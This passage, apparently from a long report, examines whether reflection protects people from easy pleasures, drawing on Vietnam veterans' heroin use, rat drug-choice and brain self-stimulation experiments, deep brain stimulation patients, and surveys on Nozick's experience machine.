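The soldiers also differed from heroin users in the United States, who were mostly badly educated young men from large cities, often with a family history of drugs and crime. In Vietnam, heroin reached many soldiers who would probably never have come across it at home. Most of the men who became addicted again had used drugs before they joined the Army. During their second and third years back, drafted men were not significantly more likely to be addicted than men who had qualified for the draft but did not serve. This is good evidence that a year of cheap heroin does not make lasting addiction inevitable for an ordinary young man, but the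 comparison is imprecise. If 2% of the 284 men who had never served were addicted, that is only about six people, and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

The soldiers generally used heroin behind the lines or on leave, and they said they took it to get high, to sleep, and to deal with boredom and homesickness. The end of combat therefore seems unlikely to explain why they stopped, but going home ended their homesickness and probably much of their boredom.

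Alcohol was also easier to get at home. Many of the men were under 21, and the Army allowed enlisted men to drink only beer. About one in four had been a heavy drinker with symptoms before Vietnam, but only one in six was during his time there, and the heavy drinkers were less likely to use heroin. After their return, heavy drinking rose among the men who had used heroin, and three years later alcohol abuse was a major problem for more than a third of all the veterans. Some of the men listed in the table as recovered from heroin had therefore replaced it with alcohol, another easy satisfier.

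The veterans' own explanations sound more like reflection. They said they stayed off heroin because they feared addiction, damage to their health and arrest, and because their friends and families strongly disapproved. When Robins's team asked which drug had done the most harm in Vietnam, 90% named heroin, whether or not they had used it.

A man who had seen his friends become addicted presumably already knew in Vietnam that heroin was addictive. If so, his opinion of the drug did not stop him using it there, and it seems to have influenced him more once heroin was expensive and his family was watching. We can't be sure of this, because Robins asked about the men's attitudes only after they had come home, and some may have changed their minds by then.

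Most of those who stayed off heroin don't seem to have been fighting a craving. Among former addicts who had taken no narcotics for two years, only a quarter had felt like taking any, and only 4% reported a real craving. Berridge's theory that cravings come mainly from cues may explain this, since veterans back home would have met few of the sights and smells that went with heroin in Vietnam. Staying off a drug without craving it is much easier than what Frankfurt's unwilling addict attempts, which is to resist a strong desire for the drug.

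### Rats choosing between cocaine and sweet water

Robins could not separate the effects of heroin's price, the people around the men, and the men's own histories, because everything changed at once when they came home. Researchers who work with animals can change one thing at a time, but for decades most of them gave their rats a drug lever and no other source of reward.

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, added a second lever. One lever injected cocaine into a vein, and the other gave the rat 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then chose between them eight times, giving up the other reward each time. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and 94% of them preferred the sweet water. When the alternative was plain water, they preferred cocaine.

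The preference for saccharin over cocaine persisted after a sixfold increase in the cocaine dose, to a level not far below the one that causes convulsions. It also appeared in 11 rats whose daily cocaine intake had more than tripled over three weeks of six-hour daily access. Saccharin contains no calories, so the rats got no nourishment from choosing it. Like the veterans who took up drinking, they had moved from one easy satisfier to another.

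*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) pooled five years of such experiments from the same laboratory. Only 16 of 184 rats, or 8.7%, preferred cocaine. The share was slightly higher among rats that had taken more cocaine, but stayed below 15% even among the heaviest users.

They also measured how much more the rats valued the sweet water than cocaine, by increasing the number of lever presses it required until the rats chose each reward equally often. At that point, the sweetest solution required about 8 times as many presses as cocaine. So if cocaine required two presses, the rats would press about 16 times for the sweet water before they began to prefer the drug. When the researchers diluted the saccharin to less than a hundredth of that strength, the ratio fell to about 1.

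Earlier researchers had usually measured how hard a rat would work for one reward at a time. By that measure, the same rats valued cocaine more than sweet water, making up to twice as many presses for it. But cocaine is a stimulant, and a rat presses more vigorously just after taking it. When Cantin and colleagues made the rats wait ten minutes after each reward, the difference disappeared.

The minority of rats that preferred cocaine behaved more like our picture of addicts. Cantin and colleagues kept three of these rats hungry and replaced the saccharin with sugar, but the rats still took the cocaine. The same change roughly doubled the value of the sweet water for hungry rats that did not prefer the drug.

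Heyman cites these results to support his view that the brain changes drugs cause do not stop addicts from quitting. But the rats' refusal of cocaine has little to do with thinking about cocaine. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, trained 20 rats until they reliably chose saccharin over cocaine. They then made saccharin less appealing to half of them, first by letting them drink their fill and later by giving them injections that made them sick after drinking it. In a test where neither lever delivered anything, these rats pressed the saccharin lever just as much as the others did, although they drank much less saccharin when it was available. They were refusing cocaine out of habit, even though they no longer wanted the saccharin.

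Other researchers have questioned how far the preference for sweet water generalises. Lenoir and Cantin's teams left ten minutes between choices. *Time to choose* compared gaps of 20 seconds and ten minutes in rats choosing between food and methamphetamine. The rats chose the drug far more often when the gap was short. Cantin and colleagues argue for the long gap because, with shorter ones, cocaine would build up in the body and suppress appetite, biasing the choice. That is a fair reason when studying what a sober rat prefers, but a person in the middle of a binge is more like the rat with 20 seconds between choices.

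*Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, a study of rats choosing between cocaine and sugar, concludes that both sides are probably right. Rats strongly prefer many other rewards to drugs, and experimenters can overcome that preference by changing the dose, the effort required or the delay. Cantin and colleagues compare their small minority of cocaine-preferring rats with the 12% to 16% of people who, they estimate, become addicted after trying cocaine. It is risky to read much into the resemblance, because the figure for rats would have been higher with a weaker saccharin solution or a shorter gap.

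### Company as an alternative

Rats are social animals, but laboratories often keep them alone in cages. In the late 1970s the Canadian psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues built "Rat Park", a large enclosure where rats of both sexes lived together. They offered these rats, and rats caged alone, a choice between plain water and water containing morphine. The isolated rats drank much more of the morphine. The experiment became famous as evidence that drug use is a response to bad living conditions, but when other researchers tried to repeat it, some found a similar effect of housing and others found none, possibly because they used different strains of rat.

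Rat Park changed so much about the rats' lives that we can't tell which change mattered. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and his colleagues gave rats a choice between a lever that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. The rats chose the door more than 90% of the time, according to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), an article from NIDA, the US government institute where Venniro worked. They did so even after many days of taking methamphetamine. Company was less effective as an alternative to the drug when it was delayed or when the rats were punished for choosing it.

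Venniro's team also compared these rats with others that had stopped because the researchers took the drug away. Craving in rats tends to grow during the first weeks without a drug. The team measured it by counting how often a rat pressed the old drug lever in half an hour. Male rats that had lost their supply pressed about 15 times on the first day and 35 on the fifteenth. Males that had given up methamphetamine for company pressed about 20 times on both days. So having something else to choose seems to keep the craving from growing.

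The finding does not extend to every drug. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022) found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. Rats that lived alone worked harder for company than rats that lived in groups, but when they had to choose, they still took alcohol about 96% of the time. The rats kept choosing alcohol even when it took 10 to 16 times as many presses. Yet the same laboratory had found that only about 15% of Wistar rats prefer alcohol to saccharin.

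In these experiments, rats chose alcohol over company and company over heroin. The strain of rat and the details of the procedure probably matter as much as the drug, so this is weak evidence that rats find alcohol more attractive than heroin. The experiments do support the narrower claim that whether a rat resists a drug depends heavily on what else it can have.

### Paying people to stay off drugs

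The closest human counterpart is contingency management, a treatment in which clinics give patients money, vouchers or prizes for each drug-free urine test. Trials generally find that these patients stay off drugs more often than patients who receive only usual care. The benefit is moderate while the rewards last and shrinks after they stop, and in some trials it disappears.

The payments are often small compared with the harm addiction does, and they give patients no new information about drugs. If patients had stopped using because they had reconsidered their lives, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to fade when the payments stop. Where some of the benefit lasts, a few months without the drug may have given patients time to find work or repair a marriage, which then replaces the vouchers as an alternative to the drug. Or the patients may have reconsidered their lives. We can't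 distinguish these explanations using urine tests.

*What does a dollar mean to you?* suggests combining payments with rewards that patients value for their own sake, which might last longer than a voucher. This is still a hypothesis. Money has less effect on some people than on others. In a laboratory study that Cantin and colleagues cite, people who were dependent on cocaine chose it over money more often than long-term users who weren't dependent, whatever sum was offered.

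### When the alternatives are poor

*What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine*, by the philosopher Hanna Pickard (2026), takes its title from the older kind of experiment, in which a rat with nothing else to do presses a lever for cocaine until it dies. Pickard puts the reader in the rat's place and rejects the idea that a broken brain compels addicts to take drugs. In a Spectator podcast interview of the same name, she says that using a drug can sometimes make a kind of sense even when it seems to be killing the user.

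This is a problem for the idea that reflection protects people, because anyone thinking about giving up a drug has to compare it with the alternatives. A person with a family and a job she likes will probably conclude that the drug isn't worth it, but someone who is homeless, in pain and alone might think just as carefully and conclude that it is. Pickard also addresses readers who identify as addicts, for whom stopping presumably means giving up more than the drug.

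Poor alternatives can't explain every case of continued drug use. Some rats chose cocaine even when they were hungry and could have chosen sugar, and some people keep using a drug while they lose things they plainly care about. Pickard doubts that any single theory fits all addicts, according to Publishers Weekly's *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*.

Good alternatives also protect people less when the drug gets better or easier to obtain. Rats did not switch to cocaine when the dose was stronger, but they did when cocaine took sufficiently less effort to get than the alternative. Something similar happened in Australia in the early 1990s, when cheap, pure heroin that people could smoke came on the market. Until then, heroin had been mainly a drug of disadvantaged young people, but according to Hall and Weier its use now spread into the middle classes. Middle-class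 Australians presumably had about as much to lose in 1995 as in 1985, and were at least as able to reflect on it. The epidemic ended when the supply suddenly fell at the end of 2000, for reasons that researchers still dispute.

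## Patients who could stimulate their own brains

An electrode in the brain's reward circuits can make satisfaction easier to get than any drug does. The patient doesn't have to buy or inject anything, and each press of a button stimulates those circuits directly. This makes such electrodes a severe test of whether good alternatives or reflection can protect people from addiction.

### Rats that pressed until they were exhausted

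The psychologist James Olds was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). His laboratory soon built an apparatus that let rats switch on the current themselves. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) began the study of the brain's reward circuits.

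Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described rats that could press a pedal for up to half a second of current to the brain. A rat that got no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, as it looked out of the box's only opening, and then five times an hour or less. With current, rats pressed 200 or more times an hour, and up to 7,000 times with the electrode in the best places. They endured far more painful foot shocks to reach the pedal than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure to reach food.

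When Olds left the current available for a day or two, the result depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and thirst, kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat with its electrode in the septal area, further forward, seemed to get enough. It pressed 1,000 times a day whether the current was available for one hour or 24.

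Popular accounts often add that such rats starved to death. Hungry rats did neglect food for brain stimulation in several experiments, including Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). The conditions are clearest in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978), which tested 16 rats. The rats could get water for only half an hour a day, by pressing a lever. For four days, a lever on the opposite wall offered brain stimulation during the same half hour. The experimenters later repeated the test with food instead of water.

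Eight of the rats almost completely neglected both food and water, while the other eight kept pressing for both at a steady rate. Seven of the rats that neglected food and water had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in an area where the bundle's fibres converge. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle.

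To test whether the current had switched off the rats' hunger, Rossi and Stutz recorded when each rat stimulated itself, then delivered the same pattern of current while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as usual, so they had probably been hungry and thirsty all along and had preferred the current.

The claim about starvation is true of some rats, which lost weight because the experimenters offered food only while the current was also available. A rat that could eat during the rest of the day might choose the current over food for half an hour and stay healthy. Rats also don't always prefer stimulation to other rewards. In a later experiment with sugar pellets, they either preferred the sugar or had no preference, depending on the frequency of the stimulation and the amount of sugar.

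### Heath's patients in New Orleans

Robert Heath, who founded Tulane University's department of psychiatry and neurology, began putting electrodes in patients' brains in 1950. Most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. He reported that stimulation could make people in near-catatonic despair smile and talk, but that their symptoms returned when it stopped. To prolong the relief, he gave a handful of patients buttons to stimulate their own brains, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*.

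One of his group's experiments, published in 1963, closely copied the work on animals. The subject was a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia who had electrodes in eight brain structures, including the septal area. He had a lever and a button, and the researchers kept changing the current settings and which electrode each control switched on. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, point out that the published report never states that he consented to the experiment or understood its purpose. They regard the experiment as a clear case of mind control.

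A second report from the same year, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, described two patients under treatment and concluded that patients will press very often for reasons other than pleasure. A high number of presses therefore doesn't prove that a patient enjoys the stimulation. He might also press because he is bored or curious, or because he thinks the doctor would like him to.

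Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19, who had epilepsy and had been in hospital repeatedly for suicidal depression. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath placed electrodes in several parts of his brain and, for limited periods, gave him a device with buttons for stimulating them. On three occasions, B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times. In a three-hour session, 1,500 presses is about one every seven seconds. He protested each time Heath took the device away.

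Heath was also trying to make B-19, who was gay, attracted to women. He stimulated B-19's septal region while B-19 had sex with a female prostitute Heath had paid, and he claimed that the treatment worked. A later review of his work casts doubt on that claim. Few people would now accept consent to such an experiment from a man in custody. Being in custody also gave B-19 a strong reason to tell Heath what he wanted to hear, which weakens the evidence.

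### Pressing for something that gives little pleasure

It is unclear how much B-19 enjoyed the current. Moan and Heath (1972) reported in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that he described and showed pleasure, euphoria and relaxation. But according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, he expressed no delight in the sensations, and Heath wondered whether he was bad at expressing his feelings. Gizmodo reports that Berridge reviewed the records in 2004 and disagreed with the usual view that the pressing was a sign of pleasure.

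Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking offers an explanation. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a large, widely distributed brain system for wanting and a smaller set of "hotspots" for liking. An electrode excites the cells near its tip, including cells at least half a millimetre away in Olds's rats. A surgeon who aims at the reward system is therefore much more likely to hit a part that produces wanting than one that produces pleasure. Consistent with this, when Olds and his colleagues tried to sample the middle and front of the rat brain at random, rats worked for stimulation at 36 of 76 sites and avoided it at only 11.

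If the current mainly produces wanting, pressing can sustain itself. Each press makes whatever is at hand seem more attractive, and for a patient alone with the button, that is mostly the button. He presses again, which renews the wanting, so he can keep going even if no single press feels very good, though to an observer he seems to be enjoying himself greatly.

This can't be the whole explanation, because animals can still pursue the stimulation after a long break. Olds trained hungry rats to run through a maze to a pedal that stimulated their brains. On the first day, their first run took more than 100 seconds. On the next three days, their first runs took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds, although they had received no current since the day before. Berridge could reply that the maze had become a cue that triggered wanting, as a syringe does for a heroin user. But a rat that remembered a great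 pleasure would also run fast, so the rats' speed doesn't show whether they were driven by a cue or by the memory of pleasure.

Researchers also disagree about the wiring. Berridge links wanting to dopamine, but the fibres in the medial forebrain bundle that respond most readily to current do not contain dopamine. Researchers long favoured the view that these fibres pass their signal on to dopamine cells. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes an experiment that challenges this view. Some rats worked for electrical stimulation and others for light that activated their dopamine cells directly. A drug that prolongs dopamine's action made both groups work harder, but in different ways, which suggests that the two signals affect behaviour by separate routes. If so, wanting could still be distinct from liking, but it would depend on more than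 dopamine.

The evidence about whether B-19 felt pleasure is poor on both sides. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into his data, and Heath's conversion experiment depended on B-19 feeling pleasure. Berridge was working from old records and had a theory of his own to support. B-19's pressing alone doesn't show whether he felt pleasure, but other patients with electrodes plainly did.

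### A pain patient with her own stimulator

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes one of them, a 48-year-old American woman with severe chronic pain. Her electrode was in a part of the right thalamus that relays touch and other bodily sensations. Unlike B-19, she had her own stimulator to use whenever the pain got too bad, and she could adjust the current herself.

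She soon found the stimulation erotic, particularly near full power. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, over the next two years she spent whole days stimulating herself, lost interest in her husband and children, and often neglected to wash. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. The stimulation set off an irregular heartbeat several times, but she carried on. She finally sought help because her family pressured her.

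This is the most worrying of the human cases. B-19 was in custody, so he may have kept pressing partly because he had little else to do, like a rat alone in a cage with a cocaine lever. This woman had a family at home and lost interest in them. She must have noticed at least some of the harm, since part of it was on her own finger, but whatever she thought about it didn't stop her for two years. Her verbal abilities deteriorated during stimulation, which may have made it harder to think things over.

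However, she first sought relief from pain that doctors had been unable to treat by other means, not pleasure, and switching the device off may have meant feeling that pain again. Portenoy et al. conclude that the case establishes "the potential for addiction" to deep brain stimulation, which is as much as one patient can establish. The case shows that this can happen to someone with a home and a family, but not how often it does.

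### A patient who asked to be a little happier

In modern deep brain stimulation, a battery under the skin sends a continuous current to electrodes in the brain, and a clinician chooses the settings. Patients usually can't turn up the current themselves, but they can ask the clinician to do it. A 33-year-old German man asked for a stronger current after going to a hospital in Tübingen to have his battery replaced. He had an anxiety disorder and severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes intrusive thoughts and rituals that a person feels driven to perform. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system.

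The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his feelings from 1 to 10 at each.

| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, the man smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, his ecstasy was almost out of control and his anxiety came back. They agreed on 3 volts, where his mood and anxiety were both roughly normal and the $5,000 battery would last reasonably long. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

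Synofzik refused, arguing that it might be unhealthy to live in permanent rapture and that a person should have room for natural changes of mood. The man gave in and agreed to come back for check-ups. He soon stopped coming, and the doctors lost track of him. Nautilus speculates that he found a more obliging doctor, but he could have stopped for other reasons.

The man turned down the highest setting only because it made him anxious, which is closer to dislike than to reflective rejection. He accepted 3 volts, but the next day he asked for a modest increase. This second request may have been a considered judgement, since he had slept on it, his mood was about normal, and he didn't ask for the maximum. If it was, it favoured the easy satisfier.

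### Whether a request made under stimulation is the patient's own

Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist in Amsterdam, and his team implanted electrodes in a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder, probably in the nucleus accumbens, the target his hospital uses. Her compulsions did not lessen, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy. She asked Denys to leave the setting as it was because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

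We might object that the current had produced her request. As far as anyone can tell from the case, she understood her situation and could weigh it, so she was competent to decide. But Frankfurt's test is whether she approved of the desire that moved her, and the current might have produced that approval as well as the desire. Some philosophers would accept her approval if she knew how the change had come about and endorsed it afterwards, while others would want her to have endorsed it beforehand.

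One check would be to ask her again with the stimulator off. If she still wanted the same setting, it would be harder to attribute the wish to the current. But some patients whose compulsions have not improved feel worse with the current off than they did before treatment, and they may agree to anything that would end that feeling. Even if the request was fully her own, Denys wouldn't necessarily have to grant it. Respect for autonomy mainly protects patients' right to refuse treatment, and doesn't entitle them to whatever treatment they want.

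There is some direct evidence that stimulation can change how patients judge their own desires. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, interviewed 18 patients at Denys's hospital, all with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Many worried little about how they had changed, whether or not the changes were welcome. One man had become sloppy and did not care at all, which surprised both him and his family. If stimulation makes people more easy-going in general, it probably also makes them less concerned about being stimulated.

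Yet these patients could still judge their own desires. Five reported a stronger sex drive. Three saw it as the return of a natural desire that their illness had suppressed, while the other two felt that it was not normal and did not fit them. These two took a view of a desire they found in themselves, which Frankfurt's wanton never does.

Seven of the 18 had episodes of hypomania, a state of unusual energy and high spirits, usually after an increase in voltage. The episodes lasted about two days, and most of the seven enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer. Two thought their energy and good mood were a bit "too much". Wanting more of something like a drug high was therefore the usual reaction, and the Tübingen patient's request was not especially strange.

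All 18 said they preferred to have the stimulation, including those whose compulsions had barely improved. Many had been unable to leave the house, and some had considered suicide. Fourteen said they felt freer, and mentioned things like studying or taking care of a sick parent. For most of them, the device seems to have made it easier to get what they already valued. An easy satisfier makes that harder, so their preference shouldn't be counted as giving in to an easy pleasure.

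### Why most stimulation doesn't lead to craving

By the early 2010s, surgeons had implanted electrodes in the brains of more than 35,000 people with Parkinson's disease, tremor and similar disorders. Patients do not usually seem to crave the current, even when the electrodes are in the reward system. Only one of de Haan's 18 patients reported any craving, which was for alcohol and passed. Koivuniemi and Otto mention another patient, who received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for anxiety. His anxiety did not improve, but his dependence on alcohol largely went away.

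Part of the reason is which part of the brain surgeons target. In 2005, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published the first study of deep brain stimulation for severe depression. Mayberg chose an area that seems to be overactive in depressed people. Her first patient felt a sudden calm that lasted only while the current was on, but the lasting benefit came gradually and without euphoria. Another patient, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain to her that this wouldn't happen.

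Mayberg thinks it naive to stimulate the reward system directly, and predicts that patients treated this way will demand more and more current. Thomas Schlaepfer, Synofzik's co-author on the Tübingen patient, disagrees. He and his colleagues treat depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, and he says too much current there has at worst given people a tingling feeling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. The two are rivals, each with a treatment to defend. Controlled trials of Schlaepfer's treatment have not yet shown a clear advantage over sham stimulation, although many patients in open studies improved quickly and stayed well.

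If Schlaepfer is right about the side effects, these patients responded very differently from rats with electrodes in this bundle, which neglected food and water. The human target may not match the one in rats, since anatomists still argue about how the bundle runs in people, and the currents also differ. But the most important difference is probably that these patients have no button. The current runs all day whatever they do, so it doesn't reward any particular action that they could keep repeating. Similarly, Rossi and Stutz's rats went back to eating and drinking when they received the same stimulation without pressing for it.

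If patients stay out of trouble because a clinician holds the controls, their good record is no evidence that they would resist raising the current themselves. The clinician keeps the easy option out of reach, as a law or a high price would. Comments from the Tübingen patient and de Haan's hypomanic patients suggest that at least some of them would have turned the current up. But turning it up is very different from using it compulsively, and with his own dial the Tübingen patient might have settled at 3.5 volts and got on with his life.

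### What is missing from the cases

Under this report's definition, only someone who controls a pleasant current can refuse it on reflection. Only Heath's patients and Portenoy's had any control, and there is no record of any of them trying the current, enjoying it and then deciding to leave it alone. At first sight, the electrode cases therefore seem to give much less support to the idea that reflection protects people than the drug surveys do, since most people in those surveys who try cocaine never become dependent on it.

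But the surveys counted everyone who had tried a drug, and nobody has done the same for people who could stimulate their own brains. Heath chose his own patients, all of them seriously ill, and wrote most about the ones with dramatic results. Doctors publish a case like that of Portenoy's patient because it is unusual. They would have had little reason to write about a woman who felt the same erotic sensation but decided to use the device only for her pain. We can't tell from Portenoy's report whether one in ten such patients would end up like her or one in ten thousand.

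## The experience machine: what people say they would refuse

Philosophers have asked more than two thousand people about an imaginary machine that gives its users any experience they like, a choice similar to the one that patients with their own stimulators faced. The surveys include everyone who answered, but none of them had ever felt what the machine would offer.

The experience machine is a thought experiment from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), a passage in the philosopher Robert Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank, unaware that you are there. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years.

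Nozick tries to rule out practical reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside to look after them. He asks readers to ignore who would service the machines and any distress just before plugging in, since it would be trivial compared with a lifetime of bliss. In his 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of your life, and friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines. The alternative is an ordinary life rather than one of torture, and he doesn't object to trying the machine for a while.

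Nozick expects us to refuse the machine, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world that people had made up, without contact with any deeper reality. He thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about mind-altering drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality.

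Nozick then imagines machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would turn us into any sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any effect on the world that we would have produced ourselves. He finds these disturbing too, because they would live our lives for us. He suggests that perhaps we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality.

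### From refusing the machine to valuing reality

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person and only pain is bad. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument in steps, which are roughly these:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than real life.
2. Most reasonable people say they would prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
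3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for people in itself, so hedonism is false.

The last step is about what is good for people, and it can fail even if the others hold, since most people might value the wrong things. The third step matters more for whether reflection protects anyone. People who refuse because they want something pleasure cannot give them should keep refusing as the pleasure improves, but a free trial might change the minds of those who refuse out of caution or habit.

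The first tests of the second step supported it. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 71% refused a shorter version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 77% of the 1,642 who answered said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. That survey asked only "would you enter?", and its organisers, Bourget and Chalmers, explain in *Editors' thoughts* that they left readers to fill in the details.

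### Why someone who wanted only pleasure might refuse

A person who cares only about how their life feels could still refuse the machine, because they might not believe that it works. If they suspect that it could break down or turn into a nightmare, they may expect less pleasure from it than from real life, even if Nozick tells them to assume otherwise. In Weijers's study, 34% of the students who refused gave reasons that rejected some part of the scenario in this way.

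People who refuse the machine might also think they owe something to others. Hedonism is a claim about what is good for a person, so a hedonist can consistently give up some pleasure to look after a child. Nozick told readers to set such obligations aside, but some of Weijers's students still wrote that they had responsibilities to others. In a later study by Guido Löhr (2019), one philosopher answered that they could not ignore "my husband and son".

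The most discussed explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Someone unsure which of two lives would be better may stay in the one they have. In Nozick's scenario that is real life, so the bias would lead them to refuse the machine, just as valuing reality would.

Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that philosophers could separate the two by reversing the story, and Felipe De Brigard later tried it. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010), students imagined being told that they had been connected to an experience machine by mistake and had spent their whole life so far in it. They could go back to their real life or stay and have the memory of being told erased. De Brigard told one group nothing about their real life, another that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were a multimillionaire artist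 in Monaco.

The Monaco version is the most useful, because people with different motives should answer it differently.

| What moves the person | Offered the machine | Already in the machine, with a rich life in Monaco outside |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting contact with reality | Refuses | Leaves |
| Wanting only pleasure | Accepts | Leaves, if they expect to be happier in Monaco |
| Preferring things as they are | Refuses | Stays |
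| Distrusting the machine | Refuses | Has no reason to stay |
| Duty to family and friends | Refuses | May stay, if they still feel bound to the people they know |

When their real life was described as being in Monaco, half of the students chose to stay in the machine. Neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains that very well, since life in Monaco seems to offer plenty of both. When real life wasn't described, 54% chose reality, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, and when it was described as being in prison, only 13% did.

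Each group had only 24 students, so any of these percentages could easily be off by 20 points in either direction, and the difference between 54% and 50% is one person. De Brigard also didn't give his students Nozick's original scenario. We can still make a rough estimate by comparing them with Weijers's students, 84% of whom chose reality. If the bias pushes people equally hard toward whichever life they start in, the unbiased share lies halfway between the two results:

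(84% + 54%) / 2 = 69%

This would leave a clear majority choosing reality. It probably overstates their share, though, because De Brigard did not tell students in the neutral version that real life would be less pleasant, so they could choose reality without knowingly giving anything up.

Basil Smith, who ran his own surveys in 2011, pointed out another difference. Anyone who leaves the machine in De Brigard's story loses everyone they have ever known. Refusing to give them up, even for a villa in Monaco, isn't obviously irrational, so some of what looks like status quo bias may be attachment to particular people.

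### What remains after the corrections

Weijers tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life. Weijers asks readers to imagine that they have tried such a machine and found it vastly more enjoyable than normal life. They then say what would be best for Boris himself, assuming that the machine always works and ignoring the effect on his family and friends.

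Of 77 students, 54.5% chose the machine for the stranger, compared with 16% who chose Nozick's machine for themselves. Weijers also tested the changes one at a time (*Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers, 2018). Removing the distractions raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger added another 12, and so did dividing his past life evenly between the machine and reality. The total increase is more certain than the effect of each change, because a 12-point difference between groups of about this size could be partly due to chance.

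In his 1989 version, Nozick asks what we would want for our children. He thinks few of us would wish them a happy life that depended on deceptions they never discovered, with unfaithful partners and friends who sneered behind their backs. Choosing for a stranger may remove a bias, but people may also care less about whether Boris's life is a sham than about whether their own or their child's is. Even so, 45% of the students thought Boris should choose his real life, which sounds fairly miserable.

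Weijers later surveyed American adults recruited online, instead of students, and asked them what would be best for themselves. Of 140 people, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in the machine. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. They would never have contact with these people again, but inside the machine they would seem to meet improved versions of them. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

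So much of what people valued in reality seems to have been the real people in it. That motive is closer to loyalty or love than to the contact with a deeper reality that Nozick had in mind. But nearly a third still chose reality when nobody they knew was left there.

In the first of these groups, people who were more interested in virtual reality, or had felt depressed more often in the past week, were more likely to accept. Someone whose real life feels bad has less to give up, much as Pickard argues about drugs. But both results may be due to chance, because Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for the number of tests, and neither was a clear predictor in the second group.

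Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, rewrote the Boris story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Nearly everyone seems to give reality some weight.

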